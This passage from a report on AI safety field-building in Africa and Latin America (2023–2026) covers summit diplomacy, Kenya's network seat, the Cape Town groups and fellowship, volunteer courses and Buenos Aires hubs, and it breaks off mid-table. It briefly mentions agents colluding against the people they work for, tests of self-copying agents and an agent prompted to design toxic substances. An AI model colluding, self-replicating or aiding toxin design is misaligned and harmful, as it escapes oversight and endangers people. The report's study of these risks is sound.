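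The International AI Safety Report was somewhat more open. Wiaterek and colleagues note that the advisers to the 2025 edition included representatives of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya, the three African states that had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul. Brazil, Chile and Mexico also named advisers. Advisers could comment on the evidence, but the role gave their governments no part in testing the models.

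### Kenya and the network of institutes

In Seoul, the eleven parties also signed a statement, published by the UK government as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), that became the founding document of a network of AI safety institutes. Officials and technical experts launched the network in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair. According to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), from the American standards body ANSI, the network would work on the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models on which others build products) and risk assessment for advanced systems. It is a forum for technical cooperation and does not regulate anyone.

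CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that in September 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that Kenya, rather than Germany or Italy, would be the network's final member at that stage. Germany and Italy had signed the network's founding statement, but Kenya had not. American interest in Kenya was strong at the time. Four months earlier, Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, had announced a $1 billion digital investment there. It is unclear whether that influenced the choice.

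Kenya had no AI safety institute when it joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network (2024) described its founders as institutes and "government mandated offices", so a country with only an office could take part. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya at the launch. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, from the national broadcaster KBC, called Kenya the first and only African country in the group.

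Language testing is a more promising way for Kenya to contribute to the network than large automated evaluations of frontier models, which are a core part of many institutes' work. Segun and colleagues point out that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, which makes such evaluations hard for African teams to run. In 2025 members of the network jointly tested models in about ten languages, including Kiswahili, which is the sort of testing ministers had asked for in Seoul. A Kenyan who speaks Kiswahili can judge, without a supercomputer, whether a model's refusal holds up in translation.

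At the end of 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "Safety" from the name.

Kenya was one of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to its founding documents, but writers disagree about whether Africa is in the network. In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues called "Africa's exclusion" from its discussions a critical gap. Three months later, Segun and colleagues, including Wiaterek and Abungu, counted Kenya as a member. The May complaint is wrong if it means that no African government belongs, but fair if it means that the continent has no collective voice there, as neither the African Union nor the Africa AI Council was a founding member. The complaint would apply better to Latin America, because none of its governments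 was a founder. Chile was left out even though it signed all three summit texts.

### The African Union's strategy and the Africa AI Council

The African Union published its Continental AI Strategy in 2024, and Segun and colleagues welcome it as an effort to define an African perspective on AI. Safety is one of its 15 areas for policy action. The eleventh calls for technical standards to keep AI systems safe and secure across the continent. Under it, the Union asks for three things:

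- new rules from governments on the safety and security of "advanced and complex AI Systems", a phrase broad enough to include frontier models
- an annual conference on AI safety and security in Africa
- an expert group on what AI means for peace and security.

The Union has since appointed the expert group. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues were still calling for the annual conference. They also thought the strategy had too few technical measures, such as systems for detecting misinformation, and cited a critique Grace Chege wrote for ILINA in September 2024. The larger difficulty is that the Union depends on member states to turn the strategy into laws and enforce them.

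Governments endorsed the Africa AI Council at the Kigali summit in April 2025. Smart Africa, the alliance behind it, has 40 member countries, promotes digital development and grew out of a 2013 meeting in Kigali. It runs the Council with partners including Qhala, a Nairobi technology company, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

According to Wiaterek and colleagues, the Council had no public agenda a month after the summit. Smart Africa's director general, Lacina Koné, said the Council's purpose was to help the continent use AI to transform its economies, industries and societies. He warned that failing to invest would mean economic loss and growing dependence on the United States and China. Koné did not mention safety in these statements, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected the Council to avoid positions that favour heavy regulation. Segun and colleagues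 judged that the summit's declaration also contains little about safety.

### The proposal for a regional task force

In a brief that the Brookings Institution in Washington published in May 2025, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo tried to give the Council a two-stage safety agenda before it settled on another one.

The Council would first convene a temporary working group of African AI safety experts, which the three thought could happen immediately. The group would develop a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it in international meetings, including those of the institutes' network. The three argued that governments absent from such meetings miss information about risks because nobody will volunteer it to them. The Council would host the group but leave it independent enough to work with others.

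The group would then help set up a permanent regional task force. Its members would check whether models used in Africa met their safety standards. They would also do research that African governments lack, on how AI risks would appear in their own countries. The case for a regional body is mostly about time and scarce expertise. Other advisers had suggested taking 12 to 24 months or longer to build national AI governance, but the proposal reflected a view that AI was advancing too quickly for that. Countries could pool their experts now and build national units in parallel. As those units matured, the task force would become a forum for sharing what they had learned.

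This is a sensible plan for a continent with few specialists, and cheaper than an institute in every capital. Its weak point is the choice of host, because a body that checks models against standards will sometimes have to call a product unsafe, while the Council's partners want African countries to adopt AI faster. Independence would help the working group give advice, but a task force would need governments to act on its findings. The brief does not explain why they would, where the task force would sit, or how much autonomy it would have.

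The authors suggest building on existing centres and name three: Action Lab Africa, the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg and ILINA. Abungu, as ILINA's coordinator, had an interest in the outcome, though it would have been hard to leave ILINA off such a list in 2025.

Little had come of the proposal by the autumn. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, an account of a webinar on 9 September 2025, reported that Africa still had no dedicated policy centre or research institute for AI safety, despite several calls for a task force under the Council, and it mentioned no working group. Four months is a short time for a new council, but the proposal had favoured a regional body because it could act quickly.

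The speakers raised different risks. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described prompting his own AI agent to design toxic substances, and warned that somebody could release such an agent without anyone knowing what had happened. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa said that safety without justice was "just safety for some". Both wanted African institutions to act.

### How many African states were doing anything

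Segun and colleagues report that 26.8% of African states had some concrete activity on AI safety. They took the figure from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa published in 2024. Segun and Adams both work at the center.

The index covered 138 countries in 19 areas, one of which is "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". Its researchers looked for evidence of government frameworks, government actions, and work by non-state actors. Segun and colleagues counted a country as active if the researchers had found evidence of at least one of these. Of the 41 African countries in the index, 11 (26.8%) met this standard. Africa's average score for safety, accuracy and reliability was the lowest of any region.

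Segun and colleagues gathered their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so the figure describes Africa up to the month of the Bletchley summit. It does not cover the African Union's strategy, Kenya's entry into the network, or the draft policy framework that South Africa released for comment in 2024, which has a section on safety and security. The researchers give the dates in a footnote, but in their abstract they present the figure as part of an analysis of current strategies, and Research ICT Africa repeated it that way.

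The threshold was also low. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and Segun and colleagues cite its Digital Masterplan as an example. The passage they describe calls for a future national AI plan that would ensure systems are safe before wide use, which is a weak form of concrete activity. A country might even have passed without its government doing anything, since work by non-state actors could be enough on its own.

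The old data understate what governments were doing by 2025, while the low threshold overstates the progress of the 11 that passed. Where researchers found no evidence, they may have missed a document. The figure is good enough to show that very few African governments had begun by late 2023. It does not show how many were working on catastrophic risk, because a rule on the accuracy of medical software would presumably also count.

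Segun and colleagues report that 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A regulator could use these laws against voice-cloning fraud or a leak of personal data, although enforcement of the data protection laws is weak in many places. These laws would be much less useful against a dangerous model built abroad.

### Where the field-building groups came in

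The official lists record governments, international bodies and, for one session at Bletchley, companies, so they would not show whether a group had privately briefed its country's delegation. ILINA was the only one of the three early programmes whose people appear in the debate around the summits, through their writing. This included Chege's critique and a paper on why the Global South should care about highly capable AI, which Abungu and four co-authors published in December 2024 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Segun and colleagues cite both, and the Brookings brief followed in 2025.

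This gave a small programme in Nairobi some influence over what African researchers asked of their governments. It is harder to find a government decision that resulted from it. Kenya gained its seat in the network, the most important gain for any African state in these years, through Washington.

There is even less evidence that the Latin American programmes influenced governments at the summits. The AI Futures Fellowship finished in Mexico City about three months before Mexico signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, but nothing connects the two. Neither the fellowship nor Condor Camp was set up to advise officials, and Araújo had warned new groups against approaching officials too soon. Both programmes had held their last known rounds by the Paris summit.

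## Cape Town and the volunteer groups of East and West Africa, 2023–2026

A few students and engineers in Cape Town built an organisation that by 2026 had staff, work for the British government and a fellowship with more than 1,000 applicants. In 2025 the University of Cape Town (UCT) opened an AI safety research hub with aid money from Canada and Britain. Volunteers in East Africa and Nigeria started groups with almost no money. Nearly all the figures on this work come from the organisations themselves, several of them from appeals to donors.

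### From a student workshop to a staffed organisation

In 2023 the effective altruism society at UCT organised what it called the first South African workshop on AI safety and governance. The students held it at IndabaX South Africa, a national offshoot of the Deep Learning Indaba, which gave them an audience of machine-learning researchers. Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* (2023) lists three talks. Jonas Kgomo, founder of the grassroots group Equiano Research Lab, gave an overview of AI safety work in Africa. Zainab Chirwa, a final-year law student who chaired the society, spoke about governance. Benjamin Sturgeon, a former machine-learning engineer studying AI safety on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, introduced the technical research.

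Sturgeon stayed and became strategic director of the organisation that followed. Claude Formanek, who was also listed on the workshop programme, was managing research for its fellowship three years later.

By early 2025 the organisers were calling themselves AI Safety Cape Town and meeting at Innovation City, a venue for technology businesses. Fifteen people came to their first community evening, which the group's *Community Update* lists as sold out. Sturgeon and Leo Hyams, who later became executive director, talked about what they had learned at an AI safety conference abroad and how it had changed their strategy. Two other members, Noah de Nicola and Jaco du Toit, described tests their team was building for the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute that February).

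The institute was paying bounties to outside teams for new tests of AI agents. The Cape Town team worked on autonomous capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do without a person steering it. In these tests, the system typically gets a goal, some tools and a computer it can safely break, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. A team in Cape Town can build such tests as well as a team in London, and the institute's payment doesn't depend on where the builders live. Hyams led four people who completed four bounties, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, his group's appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support.

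Du Toit used several of these programmes to move from an online course to a research project in about six months, without having to emigrate. He started BlueDot Impact's alignment course in September 2024, went to Condor Camp's South African week that November, and worked on the British bounties from January to March 2025. He then joined Hyams to research early signs of dangerous capabilities in AI agents. As a machine learning engineer, though, he already had the skill that most newcomers take longest to acquire.

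By September 2025 the group had become AI Safety South Africa. A short item with a video interview in TimesLIVE's *Innovate Africa* presented the group's mission as giving African businesses, regulators and communities a say before others made decisions for them. The interview was friendly, as the interviewer, Kieno Kammies, was a co-founder of Innovation City, where the group held its meetings.

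The group said in the Manifund appeal that it had run two courses based on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, each with more than 100 participants. Hyams claimed to have supported at least ten people in major decisions to move into AI safety, among them a software engineer at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellow. "Supported" could mean anything from a long mentorship to one useful conversation, but ten is a believable number for a city where nobody had organised AI safety work three years earlier.

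The regular meetings stayed small. Fifteen people came to an evening of talks late in 2025, the same number as at the first one, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025). Du Toit spoke about cheaper ways to test whether AI agents can copy themselves and adapt. Another member, Karabo Mokoena, argued that the EU's AI Act would not spread to South Africa by itself but that the country should borrow parts of it. Five people attended a discussion of an essay on using insurance, standards and audits to reduce AI risk, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Reading Group & Discussion*. At these sessions everybody reads the paper in silence for 45 minutes and then discusses it for 45, so nobody has to prepare.

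Another session was on the paper by Segun and colleagues about an African agenda for AI safety. AI Safety South Africa chose it because members kept asking how AI would affect the Global South and what part Africa should have in governing it. With Apart, the group also hosted Cape Town sites for two weekend research sprints, one on AI safety in the Global South and one on "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems have real preferences or experiences that matter morally. Few people in African ministries would have considered AI welfare a priority. However, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Digital Minds Research Sprint*, the second sprint filled all 30 places and had a waiting list. It required no background in the field and provided lunch.

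### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship

The group's largest project ran from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. It includes multi-agent safety, which deals with dangers that arise when many AI agents interact, such as collusion. It also covers gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over work and decisions, without any dramatic seizure of control.

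AI Safety South Africa ran the programme with three partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation supplied research oversight, mentors and some of the money, and UCT's AI Initiative linked the programme to a university. The third partner was Principles of Intelligence (also known as PIBBSS), which had run its own fellowships since 2022 and whose method the organisers adapted. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, with $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights from anywhere in the world. In September 2025 the organisers had funding for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15, arguing that part of a fellowship's value is the people one meets there. The programme ended up with ten fellows.

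The fellows had mentors at Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, and research managers in Cape Town to help them week by week. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published an account in June 2026, the work presented at the end included these projects:

- Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can draw out people's views and represent them faithfully when the agents deliberate with each other.
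- Omer Abead designed a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) for whether an agent in a network can tell when it is appropriate to share private information.
- Akash Kundu studied cooperation based on similarity.

At a workshop in Stellenbosch that March, Kundu presented work on whether AI models cooperate more when they perceive the other player as similar. The idea can be explained through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither did. Rational players are usually expected to betray, but if the two are so similar that they will make the same choice, cooperation is better because they will either both cooperate or both betray. Whether models reason this way matters because copies of one model may soon negotiate with each other quite often. Cooperation has benefits, but agents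 that cooperate easily with their own kind could also collude against the people they work for.

More than 80 guests attended the closing showcase at UCT. Hyams said that the fellowship had "proved that we run world-class programmes from Cape Town". It did prove that the group could recruit well-known mentors, house ten people for three months and get them to finish presentable work. The foundation's account covers projects and attendance but not publications or jobs, though it was early to look for those two months after the fellowship ended.

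The acceptance rate is weaker evidence of the programme's quality because it measures demand. Over 1,000 people applied for ten places, and about one in 100 got in, which makes the fellowship sound harder to enter than MATS or Pivotal, programmes with much longer records. But the fellowship was in an attractive city, with all expenses paid, and was open to people at any career stage. The rate is still useful for persuading a funder to pay for more places.

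### What it did for African researchers

The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. If each fellow counts towards one country, between two and four of them were African.

This was partly by design. The organisers told donors they wanted to provide "pathways for African talent into AI safety research", to offer a base to international researchers who struggle to get visas elsewhere, and to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs. With only ten places, these aims conflicted. African applicants competed with people from Oxford and Stanford, some of whom had probably already worked with researchers like the mentors, and the people who most need a first research placement tend to lose such contests. ILINA avoids the problem by admitting only Africans.

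The open competition probably helped to attract mentors, and it let the African fellows spend three months working beside peers whom they would otherwise have had to go abroad to meet. Visa rules make such travel hard for somebody with a Sudanese passport. The organisers said that their applicants included African researchers with papers at leading machine learning conferences, but they did not say how many of the 1,000 applicants were African, so nobody can tell whether African applicants did better or worse than others.

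The programme also benefited South Africans who were not fellows. It paid for research managers, including Formanek, who did his PhD at UCT. Such jobs are scarce in the region, and they train people who might supervise the next intake. On 27 March 2026 the fellows presented their work at Stellenbosch University, in a workshop that AI Safety South Africa held with the university's Policy Innovation Lab. Gray Manicom, a researcher at the lab, also spoke, about using mechanistic interpretability to adapt AI models to African contexts.

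Cape Town will host a larger fellowship soon after the first. PIBBSS, an established foreign organisation, announced a programme there for about 20 researchers from November 2026 to February 2027, its first in the Southern Hemisphere (PIBBSS, 2026). The programme is aimed at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, accepts applicants from all countries and pays the same $3,000 a month. Whether it helps African researchers will depend on how many get in, and a programme at this level draws on a smaller pool in Africa than one open to undergraduates.

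The Cape Town group changed its name around the same time, for reasons that are unclear. Its page on the donation site Every.org carried the name AI Safety South Africa on 1 May 2026 and Cape Institute for Safe AI by August, though the group was still listing events under the old name that month. Both versions of the page describe an organisation that develops talent in Southern Africa to prepare for AI risk. Both also name its host as Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity that receives and handles grants for other groups.

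### The African Hub at the University of Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a joint project of UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance, opened on 28 September 2025. The Global Center is the South African research organisation behind the index that Segun and colleagues used. The Hub's leaders are Jonathan Shock, director of UCT's AI Initiative, and Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund it through their AI4D (AI for Development) programme. A Canadian official said at the launch that the Hub was one of 13 such laboratories worldwide.

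The Hub and the fellowship share a university and a director, but they started from different ideas of safety. According to *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025), Shock said at the launch that existential risks were important, but that far less attention had gone to AI's effects on peace and security in African societies. He named election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs. The British government funded both approaches in Cape Town. Its AI Security Institute paid for tests of what autonomous agents might do, and its foreign ministry paid for research on AI's current effects on African voters, workers and women.

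The UCT AI Initiative lists a long programme of training as planned:

- two courses at honours level, a one-year degree that South African students take after a bachelor's: one interdisciplinary, on African AI safety, peace and security, and one technical, in mathematics
- free online courses for other laboratories in the AI4D network
- workshops on red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses
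- a curriculum on AI diplomacy for African policymakers
- hackathons every quarter, fellowships and exchanges.

It gives 15 honours places, four master's places and one PhD place. It is unclear whether these 20 places cover one year or the whole three-year project. The total is close to a target in UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes*, which is to train more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries. The other targets are at least six publications and a tangible influence on policy in two or more African countries. Influence on policy is hard to demonstrate, and the Hub's leaders would do well to say in advance what would count.

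According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), a major part of the research under way concerns harms to women and girls, such as synthetic images and disinformation. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles". From these they are drawing up a taxonomy of the harms and a register that records them so that people can track and respond to them. They also look for harms that existing policy does not cover. Regulators need this sort of evidence before they can act, and a foreign laboratory would find it hard to collect.

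Progress on teaching is harder to establish. The honours courses were still listed as plans, and it is unclear whether any students have taken up the 20 places. Universities approve new courses slowly, so a year between the launch and the first class would not be unusual. The Global Center moved faster with its own teaching. It planned its free online course, *Introduction to Responsible AI*, for 200 people and received more than 1,000 registrations, though online courses commonly lose most registrants before the end.

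### AI Safety East Africa

Far fewer people passed through the volunteer courses in East Africa, but the organisers did say how many finished. AI Safety East Africa taught the basics of technical AI safety and AI governance to people in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Sudan during 2025. Immaculate Odwera and Mercy Kyalo, two of its co-founders, set out the results in an appeal for a small grant. These are the group's own figures:

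| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | More than 150 | – |
| Admitted, in four cohorts | 40 | About 27% at most |
| Finished with a certificate | 22 | 55% |

At most about one in seven applicants to AI Safety East Africa's course finished it. The group turned away at least 110 people before teaching began, and only 18 dropped out during the course. The 55% completion rate is respectable for a volunteer-run course and close to the share of participants who submitted a project in BlueDot Impact's June 2024 round, which had paid staff. The comparison is rough because it is unclear what AI Safety East Africa required for a certificate.

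The organisers blame the small intake on a shortage of volunteers and facilitators. Cohorts averaged ten learners, so taking every applicant would have required about 15 cohorts, each with a facilitator. The facilitators, who came from Kenya, Nigeria and Sudan, were unpaid and had to attend every week and know the material well enough to answer questions. The 22 graduates are an obvious source of new facilitators, though many will have jobs or still be studying.

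The 110 rejections surely meant fewer than 110 lost researchers, since filling in a form takes minutes and some of those applicants would have dropped out in the first week. If all 110 had been admitted and had finished at the same rate as the learners who got in, about 60 more people would have earned certificates. That figure is better treated as an upper limit, because organisers presumably chose the more promising applicants.

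The group also had trouble after the course. Learners started technical and governance projects that the organisers considered promising, but unfinished projects piled up because there was nobody to guide them. People quickly lose interest in a half-finished project, especially if it was their only link to the field. Two months with a mentor would probably have helped these learners more than another introductory course. The founders had paid for everything themselves in the first year, and warned that the group might become inactive without a grant.

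The appeal does not report what the 22 graduates did next. The group had more than 100 members across LinkedIn and Slack, which suggests continuing interest, but the figure doesn't show how many were active.

### Nigeria and Zambia

Nigeria has two groups with similar names. AI Safety Nigeria runs courses in AI governance for researchers, policymakers and practitioners, most of whom are new to arguments about catastrophic risk. Its organisers run the courses alongside other work. It is unclear how many people have taken them or what they did afterwards.

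AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, has published much more about its plans. Its main course, APEx, is a free four-week online programme for students and people early in their careers, with individual coaching on applications for fellowships abroad. It also wants to set up university groups, each with a trained student leader who would teach the course, and to bring foreign bootcamps to Nigeria so that people do not have to travel. It hopes eventually to become the first member of a network across Africa, and to see Africans properly represented at the international AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

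These programmes are mostly still plans. The top of the group's website advertises more than six university hubs, but further down it lists four to six as a goal for the first year. The organisers are still seeking funding for that year and are surveying people to help design the APEx curriculum. They give no numbers for applicants or graduates. The lack of results is understandable in a young group, but donors can't judge its record from its list of programmes.

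The hub makes its case with harms that Nigerians can already recognise, such as loan apps that judge people on data from elsewhere, medical triage systems trained on patients outside Africa, and content moderation that misunderstands Nigerian languages. But it prepares people for careers at programmes such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which mainly work on other problems. Someone who joins because an app refused her a loan may be reading about alignment within a week. She could stay with that problem through the course's governance and policy material, but the coaching would point her towards jobs abroad.

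In Lusaka, AI Safety Zambia held its first event on 28 June 2026. *Building AI Safety Capacity in Zambia Through Community* (2026) reports that it was part of Pie & AI, a series of meetups for people interested in AI, and drew students, teachers, software developers and others. The co-founder who organised it was already Zambian ambassador for DeepLearning.AI, the community that runs the meetups. The Cape Town students had also used an existing AI event, IndabaX, to reach people in 2023. This is an easy way to begin, and it brings in people who would not have come to something called an AI safety meeting.

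### University, staff and volunteers

Unlike the other groups, a university awards degrees, has lecturers on its payroll and is likely to exist in 20 years. Officials will usually talk to a professor. University backing also matters, as the students of impactRIO in Brazil learned when their university objected to their unofficial club. But the African Hub needed an agreement between two institutions and grants from two governments before it could start, and its teaching was still mostly at the planning stage well into its first year. Its development funding and its leaders' interests also lead it to focus on present harms, so a student worried about loss of control may find fewer supervisors there.

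The staffed group in Cape Town moved faster, advertising its fellowship in September 2025 and finishing it by April 2026. It could take on contract work for a foreign institute, change its name and switch from governance courses to cooperative AI without asking a faculty board. UCT gave it institutional standing, and Ashgro handled its grants. The drawback of this freedom is that the staff must keep raising money, nearly all of it from abroad. Funders' interests can also shape the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation was already working on cooperative AI before the Cape Town group took up the subject.

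Volunteers can start in a week, and they reach places where nobody has a grant. As far as public records show, no other programme on this scale was teaching AI safety across Ethiopia, Rwanda and Sudan in 2025. Volunteers can teach an introductory course nearly as well as a paid team, but they struggle with work that takes sustained attention, such as supervising a project or keeping in touch with graduates. A group that depends on two founders' savings can also disappear when one of them changes jobs.

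These may be stages as much as separate models. The Cape Town group was itself a student society in 2023 and took about two years to become an organisation with staff, which makes East Africa's position after one year look less discouraging. But Cape Town had a strong university nearby, its members could meet in one room, and Sturgeon already had a research grant when he spoke at the first workshop. AI Safety East Africa's learners were spread over at least six countries, and its founders were paying for it themselves. A paid coordinator would help, but would not give the group a local university with people able to supervise the projects.

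## Buenos Aires and the Latin American network, 2024–2026

Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship had both run their last known rounds by the end of 2024. That year, Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo started the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), a local group that could meet every week without paying for flights or hotels. Sprejer had studied physics at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA), and De Leo had left a master's degree in computer science there. BAISH became the centre of a loose Latin American network. The groups in other countries are smaller or have published much less about themselves.

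### What the hub does

BAISH calls itself the largest AI safety hub in Latin America, and no other group in the region has published figures that contradict this. In mid-2026 its WhatsApp community had more than 250 members. Its website also lists two chat groups, with more than 190 and 140 members, whose memberships presumably overlap.

Attendance is a better guide than chat group membership, since joining a group takes only a few seconds. BAISH says 50 to 80 people come to its monthly social events, about half of them new. By comparison, Cape Town's talks drew 15 people. At that rate, BAISH's events would bring in at least 300 newcomers a year, more than the whole WhatsApp community. Most evidently do not stay, though that is normal for a free evening event.

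The teaching is on a smaller scale. BAISH has run eight groups through BlueDot Impact's courses, four other courses similar to the old AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, and a research workshop. It reports a total of over 80 participants, or about seven per course. Its longest course lasts 13 weeks. Participants read for two or three hours a week and discuss the reading for two and a half hours on Friday afternoons. BAISH says they have to attend seven of the nine discussion sessions and finish a small project to earn a certificate. The course takes about 60 to 70 hours, roughly twice as long as BlueDot's online technical course.

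At BAISH's Tuesday workshop, participants study recent safety papers and try to reproduce the methods in code. The workshop is meant for people who want to become researchers and takes about five hours a week, including preparation. Reproducing an experiment is good training because the paper shows roughly what the result should be. It also gives students in Buenos Aires some of the research experience that selective fellowships such as MATS look for. Every second Thursday, members present papers to one another and post the recordings on YouTube.

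BAISH's *Our Programs* lists all three activities for 2:30 or 3 pm on weekdays, which suits students better than people with office jobs. The Friday course and the Tuesday workshop also require good English, because nearly all the reading is in English.

### The AISAR scholarship

AI Safety Argentina (AISAR) pays students to do research at the university. Scholars work in person for 20 hours a week over six months, on subjects such as interpretability, evaluations and human oversight of AI. They receive $600 a month and a computing budget. The $3,600 total is about what ILINA paid its fellows in 2024 for projects half as long, but a part-time scholarship lets students stay enrolled while they try out research.

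The scholarship began with a $77,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé as the organisers in its record of the grant, *AI Safety Argentina* (2025). They proposed to connect master's students and recent graduates with established researchers at UBA's Institute of Computer Science. The first round ran in the second half of 2025 with six scholars, whose stipends would have come to $21,600. The rest of the grant had to cover computing and running costs, though no breakdown is public.

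BAISH says that its community started the AISAR scholarship, and elsewhere calls it a "sister project". The funder's record doesn't mention BAISH. The two are closely linked. BAISH's *Our Team* describes Sprejer as a full-time researcher through AISAR and a fellowship at Apart Research, the hackathon organiser. But a donor who credits AISAR's results to BAISH and again to Arcuschin and Martinez Suñé counts the same scholars twice.

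The scholars had supervisors from within the university, and an online seminar brought in specialists from abroad. In October 2025 Joar Skalse of Oxford spoke about reward learning, the study of how an AI system can learn what people want it to pursue. Martinez Suñé (2025), in *Seminario AISAR*, announced a November talk by Nora Ammann of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on a $70 million programme to build safety into AI systems by design. He sent the invitations to a university mailing list, where they could reach scientists who would not have gone to a BAISH social event.

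BAISH says the second round will have 15 scholars, a large increase for a programme that has run once. Finding supervisors may be harder than finding students, since a professor who can guide one project on language models might not have time for three.

### Five jobs and 20 outside places

BAISH says it was "instrumental" in placing at least five members in full-time AI safety jobs. It names three of the employers: Apart Research; Equistamp, a company that builds and runs AI evaluations; and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. It also says it helped 20 members get into outside fellowships and training programmes.

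The five include directors of the hub, though BAISH does not say how many. Carlos Giudice, one of its leaders, is probably among them. *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, an unsigned directory of Latin American groups, lists him at Equistamp and Redwood Research, an American safety organisation, after six years as a machine-learning engineer at MercadoLibre, the region's big online marketplace. With that record, he could probably have found the job without the hub, although it may have given him the idea. De Leo had been involved in AI safety since 2016, eight years before BAISH existed. So the hub may well have helped only two or three ordinary members into jobs.

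The 20 places are better evidence of what the hub does for its members, but they vary a good deal. Eight were at ML4Good's week-long bootcamps, and four each were at the mentored programmes SPAR and MARS. Two were at ARENA, a technical training course in London, and two at a programme called Cambria. These add up to 20, yet BAISH names five more programmes without giving numbers for them. Either some members attended more than one programme or the total is out of date.

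It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. BAISH has no comparison group and has published no survey of what its members had planned before they joined. BlueDot's own count fell sharply once people who already wanted a career in AI safety were excluded, and BAISH's numbers would surely fall too. People in Buenos Aires also had other ways into the field. Boske's *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course* (2025) advertised a free eight-week programme with governance and alignment tracks, starting that March, though it is unclear whether it ran. They could also apply to BlueDot's online courses.

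The ML4Good places are the result most likely to be due to the hub. Sprejer had twice been a teaching assistant at these camps, so he could tell members what the selectors wanted and whether the week was worth their time. Many students in other cities know nobody who can tell them this. On this evidence, the hub has probably sent a dozen or more people into programmes they would not otherwise have found or dared to apply to, which is a good result for volunteers. The evidence that it created five careers is much weaker.

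BAISH does not report how many of its members have left Argentina, though it could find out by emailing 25 people. Employers' locations do not show who has left, because many jobs in the field are remote. Giudice and De Leo work for foreign organisations and are still listed as leaders of the hub. BAISH also supported part of a 16-person Argentine delegation to an effective altruism conference in London in May 2026, the kind of event where people meet foreign employers. Its stated aim is to prepare people for useful positions "be it locally or abroad", so it would not count a departure as a failure. Departures still affect the local supply of teachers.

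### LANAIS

The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) launched on 28 June 2025 with an online meeting. BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event* reports that 60 people attended and that the network was modelled on a similar one in Europe. The founders thought that people interested in AI safety across the region were isolated, short of money and cut off from international debate. They promised to improve cooperation between countries, give newcomers advice suited to local conditions, and strengthen the Global South's voice in discussions of AI alignment and governance.

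LANAIS lists nine board members, by name and country:

- Brazil: Augusto Bernardi, João Lucas Duim, Juan Belieni and Carolina Oliveira
- Colombia: Fernando Avalos and Jose Gelves
- Argentina: Eitan Sprejer
- Chile: Milan Weibel
- Ecuador: Luciana Valdivieso

Mexico has two ordinary members, Angel Tenorio and Max Pinelo, but nobody on the board. The list doesn't include professions or employers, so it doesn't show whether the board has any of the policymakers the network said it wanted to connect with researchers. The network's definition of AI safety covers fairness and transparency as well as preventing accidents, which makes it broad enough for most people who work on technology policy in the region.

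LANAIS has held its launch meeting, set up a website and, according to BAISH, produced a directory of AI safety experts in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The directory can help a student in Quito, for example, find the few others in Ecuador who share the same interest. But the network promised much more, and after more than a year there is no public record of a second event, a guide for newcomers or a joint statement to any government or international body.

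Some regional cooperation has happened without using LANAIS's name. Before a hackathon that Apart ran across the Global South in June 2026, organisers from several Latin American cities held joint sessions and agreed on the same four research tracks. Tenorio, one of LANAIS's Mexican members, was among the organisers in Mexico. LANAIS may have helped these people get to know one another, though its website would not show this. But a deadline, a shared task and a foreign partner that handled the platform and prizes probably did more to get them working together than membership of a network.

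### The national groups

Most groups outside Argentina describe their work but don't report how many people do it. The table includes the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Global Catastrophic Risks Observatory), which is based in Spain but works on Latin America.

| Group | Base | Main work | Known size | Whom it tries to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| impactRIO | Rio de Janeiro | Student courses on alignment and governance | 26 people finished a course in its first year | Students and professors |
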